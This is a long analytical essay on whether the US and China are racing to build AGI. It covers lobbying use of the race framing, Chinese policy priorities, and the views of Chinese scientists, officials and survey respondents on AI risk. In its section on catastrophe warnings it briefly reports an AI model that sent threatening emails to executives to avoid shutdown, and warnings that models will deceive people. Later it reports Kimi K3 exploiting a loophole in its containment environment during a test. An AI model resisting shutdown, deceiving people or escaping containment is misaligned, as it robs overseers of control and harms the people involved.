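The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had hampered American companies without asking whether China would do the same to its own.

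But the new administration disagreed with the old one about the purpose of the race. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. If the race is not to AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China, and Sacks redefined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own. Nvidia and Anthropic, like the two advisers, said they wanted America to win, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls misguided, while Anthropic wanted them tighter.

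The race framing does not by itself settle whether a government should sell chips to China, but it has been used more consistently against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later an advocacy group with money from Meta ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Its supporters said the country would lose to China without it. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this pattern "the Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured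 Deregulation* (2025), meaning the belief that a country gains national security by giving up safety rules.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which uses the rivalry to support requests on issues ranging from data centres to copyright. The company describes the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a line that Abiri quotes. The State Council set a target for the same year in 2017.

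The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. The plan opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate, and more government purchases of AI, above all by the Pentagon. In the same months, national security specialists in Washington were complaining that the administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China.

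Spending to promote the argument has grown since. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China gain an advantage. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, as saying it is an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal will go through once somebody ties it to China.

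This lobbying explains why the claim spread so widely before anyone checked it. It doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a company can profit as easily from a true warning as from a false one.

### Who is racing whom

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, has done the most to argue that the story of a US–China AI race is false. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke say that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close, that the leadership has not made it a national target, and that public effort goes into getting businesses to adopt AI. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on reaching AGI and predict it within a few years. The race to AGI is therefore among American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

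Transformer's article is based on a longer paper, then forthcoming, that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Rendall and colleagues cite a draft of that paper, *When the chips are down*, dated 28 April 2026 and available on SSRN, a public repository for research papers, but they still listed it as unpublished in October 2026. In a separate book chapter, which they also quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These works are best counted as one line of argument, because Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to all of them.

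People outside that circle agree with part of it. Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says in Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security* that Americans are racing toward AGI while China concentrates on applying existing technology. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and thinks both are dangerous.

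The disagreement matters for policy because, if the closest rival of an American laboratory is another American laboratory, Congress could slow them both with an ordinary law, without Beijing's agreement. But a pause much longer than China's lag of seven or eight months could let the Chinese companies catch up, whether or not they had been racing.

### How the words travel

Describing AI development as a race may also help to create one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete for superintelligence if it hears often enough that it is already competing. Essays from a Cambridge project, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, make the same point. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Two recorded cases come closest to showing it.

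Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House released the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Anyone in Beijing who proposes slowing down has to explain why China should do so while the Americans say they are racing. The evidence here is one remark by an unnamed person, reported by Sacks, an American who agreed with it, and it does not show that any Chinese guardrail failed for this reason.

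The Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) has since made a similar complaint in general terms. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao writes that American officials first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. This history is one-sided, because China's State Council had called AI a strategic technology and a focus of international competition in 2017, eight years before the Action Plan. But Xiao, who wants cooperation, thinks the change in how American officials talk about AI explains why proposals to cooperate now raise the question of whether they would help the other side.

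The second case, by contrast, was a panel on the existential risks of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. His guests were the American physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Chinese guests joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), although the news site Domino Theory places them on stage. Krueger compared building superintelligence to summoning an alien species. Xue said that the international response to AI's dangers had not been very effective. The accounts of the evening don't mention either Chinese guest asking the United States to give anything up.

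The attacks had begun before anyone spoke. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Fox News portrayed Sanders as cozying up to Chinese officials, and correctly noted that Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said that questions about AI's effects on children and jobs were legitimate, but that Americans should not work them out with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan objected that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and he saw no reason to give China a say over American AI while it shut American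 companies out of its own.

Some of the hostility was about the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders had proposed a month earlier. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it "idiocy" because it would help China. A panel without Chinese guests would probably have been criticised over the moratorium too. Washington was also less united than the coverage suggests, since Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was also calling AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history.

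Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (the exchange is in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Bessent later led the AI talks with Beijing himself. He may have seen no contradiction, since a minister can want to negotiate with a rival from a position of strength and still object when the rival's experts advise Congress. But the episode shows that an American politician can draw criticism for discussing shared risks with Chinese scientists. A Chinese official who saw the coverage would have had some reason to doubt that the US was willing to show restraint.

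### Does China's behaviour fit the story?

The best evidence against a state-led Chinese race to AGI is the government's stated priorities. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry, and its pressing concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. According to Transformer, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, which runs economic planning, have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain from these technologies by using them widely rather than by inventing them first.

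China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this as caution about which approach will work. There is also some doubt about what officials mean, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than superhuman ability. One could equally emphasize that AGI is now in the national plan, but the wording is too vague to be strong evidence for or against the idea that China is racing to build it.

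A better test is where the computing power goes. To reach AGI quickly by the American method of training ever larger models, China would need to concentrate its scarce chips in a few places. Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a Manhattan-style programme. They describe policies intended to supply computing power and data to firms of all sizes. A secret programme that public documents would not reveal remains possible, but it would have to draw on the same limited stock of chips.

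Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because it sets one start-up's total funding against one investor's stake in another and leaves out Alibaba, which is much richer than Zhipu. More broadly, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

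However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Dismissing this because they run companies and don't speak for the state would be inconsistent, since the evidence for an American race to AGI also consists largely of what chief executives say and spend. By the same standard, China has AGI projects too, though with less money. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, but the companies building them evidently think it is worth trying.

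The smaller effort may be a constraint as well as a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. This explains present behaviour well, but that behaviour could change. If a shortage of chips is what keeps Chinese laboratories from an American-style race, plentiful chips could start one, and Beijing is trying hard to end the shortage. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have every incentive to build a semiconductor supply chain that depends on nobody else. Supporters of export controls can say that the controls are working, while critics can say that they are creating the independent rival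 they were meant to prevent. Triolo, who had helped to translate the 2017 plan, had joined the critics by 2025, when he argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American efforts to slow China risked a conflict and would undo progress toward global safety rules.

China's interest in military AI is clearer evidence of competition than of a pursuit of AGI. The 2017 plan names national defence among the fields that should adopt AI and calls for civilian and military projects to share resources. But armies can gain a great deal from software that recognises targets or plans supply routes without anything close to AGI, so such evidence does not show that Beijing shares OpenAI's goal of building AGI.

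Chinese models are also close to American ones. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The writer Dan Wang judged at the end of 2025 that China was behind, "but not by years". Gaps in test scores and gaps in time measure different things, and neither shows whether China intends to race. The gap would look the same if China were racing and narrowly losing or following closely because that is cheaper. The distinction may not comfort American officials much, because if American laboratories reach AGI, Chinese ones could do so within a year even if no one in Beijing had ordered it.

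The public evidence is fairly strong that the Chinese state is not currently making an all-out run for AGI, and just as strong that China is competing in AI. The government wants world leadership in AI, its own chips and a better-equipped army, and some Chinese companies want AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry is inevitable for now. Many arguments about the race go wrong because people mistake the claim that China is not racing to AGI for a claim that it is not competing at all, and respond by listing Chinese ambitions that the other side never disputed.

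### The case for an American lead

The most serious advocates of an American lead make a case that doesn't depend on China racing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would expand their AI quickly and deny rivals the key chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior military. Amodei sees the lead as a source of bargaining power, which would be useful even if China had no interest in AGI.

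A second argument is about dependence. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, fears that a country which builds on an adversary's technology gives that adversary a "strategic chokehold". He also says that China already uses advanced computing to extend its surveillance state. The same idea, from the seller's side, appears in Sacks's hope that the world will run on American technology and in the Action Plan's aim of global dominance through wide adoption. The consultancy American Global Strategies is confident about the outcome, writing in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that the "AI race is America's to lose".

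These are reasonable grounds for wanting to be ahead, but weaker grounds for giving up safety rules to get there. If the race has no finish line, a company that spends an extra month testing a model loses a month of sales and influence, which it may be able to win back. Saving that month is worth almost any risk only if the first to arrive wins everything. Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese global dominance depends on a similar assumption, or on that dominance lasting so long that the effect is the same.

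Abiri thinks the assumption fails because AI spreads too fast for any lead to last, and he takes the shrinking gap in test scores as proof. But a hawk could argue from the same figures that a few months of extra testing would use up a lead of only a few months. Which of them is right depends on what the leader could do with those months. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen compares AI to the atomic bomb. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. He quotes Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow an American superintelligence closely, as the Soviet Union followed the American bomb, unless the advantage is decisive at once.

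The American government has not acted as though it expected such an advantage. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, including by allowing Nvidia's H200 to be shipped to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced, although it tightened the rules again in November 2026.

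## What Chinese scientists say about AI risk

Chinese scientists were writing about machines smarter than people before their government published its 2017 AI plan. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, argued that nothing fundamental stopped engineers from building a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

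*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, recounts this and also covers two other scientists, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. It draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese, many of them meant only for Chinese audiences. Huang was early to take an interest in AI safety, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces in China to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Many more people have since joined the discussion, including some who think the worry is premature and some who want China to catch up with the United States first.

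### A pause or a stronger shield

Huang now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines whose "consciousness" escapes human control. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking laboratories to stop work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4.

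By mid-2025 Huang preferred building stronger defences to pausing AI development. When an interviewer asked whether safety and capability were at odds, he replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He did not disown the pause letter, and even credited it, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5. The two positions are only partly consistent. A pause would give people time to build defences, but someone who expects defences to keep up with AI's capabilities has little reason to ask for one. Huang has also called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted this would happen, and BAAI has produced little safety research.

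Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of the best safety research in China. He calls his rule for balancing safety and progress the "AI-45° Law". Under it, development should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, so that neither gets ahead. A paper from late 2024 that explains the rule also sorts safety techniques into three levels. At the lowest, training makes a model behave roughly as its designers intend. At the second, engineers can intervene in the system to correct it, and at the highest, the system checks its own behavior against human values.

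The rule is hard to follow because safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory can't tell whether it is on the line. The rule also leaves open whether a laboratory that has fallen behind on safety should slow down or spend more, a question on which Huang seems to have shifted. The Logogram essay also points out that some items on the ladder, such as understanding what happens inside a model, are still research goals rather than working tools.

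According to the essay, neither man bases his argument on rivalry with the United States. Zhou complains that work on capability is outpacing work on safety, which he could also say of American laboratories.

### Failures of control today

Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, is more worried about the machines people already have. At a 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, China, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots were about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said. He meant that systems trained on data are hard to explain and easily go wrong in ways their makers did not foresee.

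Zhang distinguished deliberate misuse of AI from accidents. He wanted to deal with misuse through the law and public opinion, and to prevent accidents through rigorous testing and supervision, from research through to use. In 2022 he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons and said fraud using faked video and audio was the more pressing danger.

Zhang hopes for a "third generation" of AI that people can understand and control better because it combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with today's learning from data. But he also thinks no machine can become truly intelligent while it obeys people completely, because intelligence requires some freedom. If he is right, Zhou's line gets harder to follow the further a laboratory moves along it. Zhang pays attention to present failures, but he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness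 of its own.

Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. He asks all countries to cooperate on standards that serve humanity as a whole, and does not single out the United States as a partner or a rival.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Andrew Yao is a dean at Tsinghua and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, lists the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI picked statements that suggest China would cooperate, but Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*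 (2025) separately cites a Chinese science news site for the warning. It also includes Yao's example of a model that tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given similar warnings to very different audiences. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In February 2026 he discussed the subject with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In excerpts China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that much of a superintelligence's thinking would probably be incomprehensible to people, so they would have less control over it. Two months later he told Senator Sanders's panel in Washington that scientists had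 no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

Zeng often says that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants. If humans treat other forms of life badly, he asks, why should a superior machine treat humans well? The analogy is weaker than it sounds, since ants had no part in designing people. He thinks the main obstacle to living safely with AI is human conduct, a concern far removed from great-power competition. On this view, an American superintelligence would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

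In 2020 Fang Binxing, a senior network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems that came to defend their own survival would be disastrous for humanity. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, said in 2023 that it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium, and that AI was a similar kind of technology. Both statements appear in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public remarks from the two countries.

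Some of these scientists have also signed joint statements with foreign colleagues. Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter and, two months later, a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Track 2 meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The 2023 statement from these dialogues calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to define red lines for AI systems. Developers would have to show regulators in advance that their most advanced models would not cross these lines. If a system did cross one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

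Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2024 statement with Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western researchers, signed it too. The signatories recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe, and wanted them to do so again. This precedent fits the more modest hope for the talks, because the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals while they coordinated.

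By 2026, superintelligence was an ordinary subject for Chinese academics. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a Fudan University report for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the state's electronics standards institute among its contributors.

### Doubts about language models

Other prominent scientists think their colleagues expect too much of language models. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Zhu Songchun said in April 2025 that the field was exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, and that attention to large models had pushed basic research aside. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces copying one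 another's AI projects would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. In these remarks, which Fu found in Chinese outlets, all three men criticized waste and hype within China and did not mention the United States.

Zhu accepts that AGI is possible. He heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and, according to Fu, directs a state-backed programme to build it. He therefore objects to the popular approach to AGI rather than to a national effort in principle. The programme is some evidence against the claim that the Chinese state is not pursuing AGI, although it does not by itself show an all-out effort.

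Scepticism about language models still affects how these scientists see the race. If larger models do not lead to AGI, the American companies have chosen the wrong approach, and China loses little by not copying them. This scepticism also makes emergency measures seem less urgent, but it does not address Zhang Bo's view that a machine can be out of control without being very intelligent.

Fu calls this scepticism "the prevailing consensus", which overstates the evidence. It comes from a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023, in which most experts took a negative view of language model development. As Fu acknowledges, they answered before Chinese companies had released any chatbots, and some may have changed their minds.

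### Company researchers who want to catch up

In January 2026, Tsinghua and the model developer Zhipu held a summit in Beijing for people who build China's leading models. A Chinese technology blogger published the transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates parts of it. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, asked whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. He also thought too few Chinese researchers were willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American laboratories could use much of theirs for new research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers.

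These researchers see rivalry with the United States as a practical matter of chips, money and boldness. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories also say they are too far behind to worry about extinction, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the reporters that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers lack the same habit of evaluating how their work affects society.

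Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, took the opposite position to the pause letter. He said Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they can "also feel the risks" that worry the Americans, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, objects that neither country should accelerate. Xu is partly right, because researchers learn about some failures only by working with capable systems. But if Chinese developers would discover the risks through accidents, China would be safer learning about them from the Americans, which is one purpose of the government talks.

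Chinese developers may already have reached the stage Xu had in mind. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The American firm Frontier Security reported that during a cyber security test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it. Thorbecke describes both cases.

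Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, wants to develop AI faster and also make it safer. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. In September Zhipu said that about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system". If the safety money comes from the same round, only about $2 billion is left for that research and everything else.

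Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, was a popular subject in China that month. On 17 September Tang wrote that an agent running on one of Zhipu's models had done most of the work of adapting another model to Chinese-made chips, and that the work had taken two weeks and raised the second model's throughput 3.2-fold. He said that full self-improvement was still far off but that AI was already improving AI on a small scale, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same day, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage plan for self-improving AI. In the first stage, an AI system carries out improvements that people have designed, and in the last it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. The researchers expected such systems to give developers a competitive advantage, but said that each update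 should pass verified tests before deployment (CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*).

*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang repeated in November that self-improvement was a critical path to AGI and would create new risks for human oversight. He may see no contradiction between the two. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which surveys what Chinese laboratory leaders have said about superintelligence, gives the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. People who expect self-improvement to produce a very capable assistant will see a problem of supervision, but those who think it will go on to superintelligence, as Zeng might, will see a possible end to human control.

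### What surveys have measured

Statements by well-known people don't show how many others agree with them. The most detailed public survey is of students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, collected 1,028 valid responses on 18–20 April 2024, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking University. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan.

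| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
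| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |

Most of these students (60.7%) thought safety depended on cooperation between the two countries. Only 17.3% thought AI could threaten the human race, so many of those who saw a need for cooperation must have had lesser dangers in mind.

Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when the students ranked the risks that AI poses, existential risk came third when all the rankings were combined, ahead of political tension and inequality. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, and misinformation second.

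Students at two elite universities in Beijing do not represent the country, and few of them build AI. Respondents had to give their WeChat account names to be paid, which may have made some of them cautious. Corvino and Li note that the questions on regulation and cooperation were the politically sensitive ones, and that the majority answers to both matched the government's preferences. The survey also predates the Geneva talks and most of the events that have made loss of control a more concrete worry.

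Polls of the wider public show a similar preference for regulating AI over pausing it. When Zeng's research centre in Beijing surveyed a Chinese sample, only 27.4% supported a six-month pause for models more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported one for all large models. But 90.8% wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models in social services. Corvino and Li cite American polls from 2023 in which 51% to 61% supported a pause.

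The Chinese public is also more optimistic. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) attributes much of this to useful products and rapid modernisation, but says officials may also be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving technology, for example.

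Figures for researchers are much scarcer. Zeng's centre surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields and reported in 2023 that 76% thought "strong AI", a term covering both AGI and superintelligence, was achievable. Most did not expect it before 2050. No comparable survey of Chinese AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which was not specific to China, put concern about existential risk at 3%, but a larger group worried about controlling future systems or giving them the right goals. A Chinese survey could likewise find very different levels of concern depending on whether it asked about extinction or control.

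### How far the experts agree

Wasil and Durgin's 2024 collection is an early attempt to compare expert views in China and the US. They first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and then favoured statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. Their American sources were mainly policymakers and testimony to Congress. They found that people in both countries worried about AI systems that improve themselves rapidly or escape human control. One difference was that Chinese standards on AI security also treated politically forbidden content as a danger.

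They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate about how likely those risks are, so their method could find shared concerns but not measure them. They acknowledged this, and called the Chinese scholars who worried about existential risk an influential minority. Some of their findings are also out of date. They noted that China had no plans for an AI safety institute, but a year later it had CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as one.

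Brian Tse, who runs the consultancy Concordia AI, made a similar claim in September 2026. He said Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). That may be true of the experts Tse deals with, but inside China a different ranking can lead to a different policy. Yao's red lines would sometimes require a developer to shut a system down, while Xu would have developers speed up.

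Much of the disagreement is about time. Huang expects AGI around 2045, which leaves two decades to build safeguards, whereas Tang has given his company two years to work on self-improving systems. A scientist who switched from Huang's timeline to Tang's would have a stronger reason to support a pause, even if their values stayed the same. Mei and Yao also make conflicting predictions about how far today's language-model methods will go. But Zhang Bo's concern about present failures is compatible with Zeng's about future ones, and better testing would help with both.

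Nobody knows how many Chinese AI researchers share Yao and Zeng's fears. Probably a minority do, judging by the students and by the engineers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The fears seem more common among people who run laboratories and institutes, but journalists and researchers are also most likely to quote those people.

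## What Chinese officials, think tanks and military writers say

When a Chinese official says that people must keep control of AI, the remark can mean different things. The official may think AI endangers everyone regardless of which country leads, which is roughly Zeng Yi's view. Or the official may see China and the United States as rivals but want them to manage some dangers together, as Bessent does on the American side. The official may also be using talk of risk to gain an advantage in the rivalry, for instance by demanding limits that would bind only American companies.

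These positions can be roughly told apart by who is asked to act. Zeng's warnings apply to anyone building superintelligence. People who want to manage risk within the rivalry usually ask both countries to take matching steps. A speaker who asks only Washington to change is more likely to be bargaining, although the complaint may also be correct.

A statement's weight also depends on the speaker's rank. Officials repeat and interpret what Xi says. State media can be ruder than diplomats. Affiliated experts (scholars at state-linked universities and think tanks who write under their own names) do not state government policy.

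### Xi on growth and control

At a 2025 Politburo session on AI, Xi told officials to promote AI research, industry and applications, improve regulation, and "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing the technology. State Security Minister Chen Yixin quotes these instructions in an article translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). Chen summarises Xi's policy as treating innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". In this summary, security is a minimum that development must meet, though Chen doesn't say how high the minimum is. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line would instead have safety and capability rise together.

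Xi spoke about safety at more length on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the four parts of his speech was about safety, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). He asked countries to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

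Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that Xi objected in the same speech to the "overstretching" of national security. He said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran (2026) notes that he did not name the United States. He offered developing countries help with AI, and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Xi thus presented AI safety as a shared problem while competing with Washington for the support of other countries.

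Xi told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and called for AI to be widely applied. The full text of the speech, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (Xi, 2026), contains nothing about AI risk or human control. A year earlier, in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), he had asked the same group to ensure that AI was "beneficial, safe and fair".

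Xi still spoke of security risks and human control when he met Trump that same day, according to Xinhua. He may have chosen his theme to suit each audience, since most APEC members want growth from AI, while Trump leads the only other country with AI as advanced as China's. But Xi evidently doesn't consider the risk so pressing that he must mention it whenever he speaks about AI.

### The security minister's fears

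Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage. The New York Times called the article the most detailed high-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's dangers, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*.

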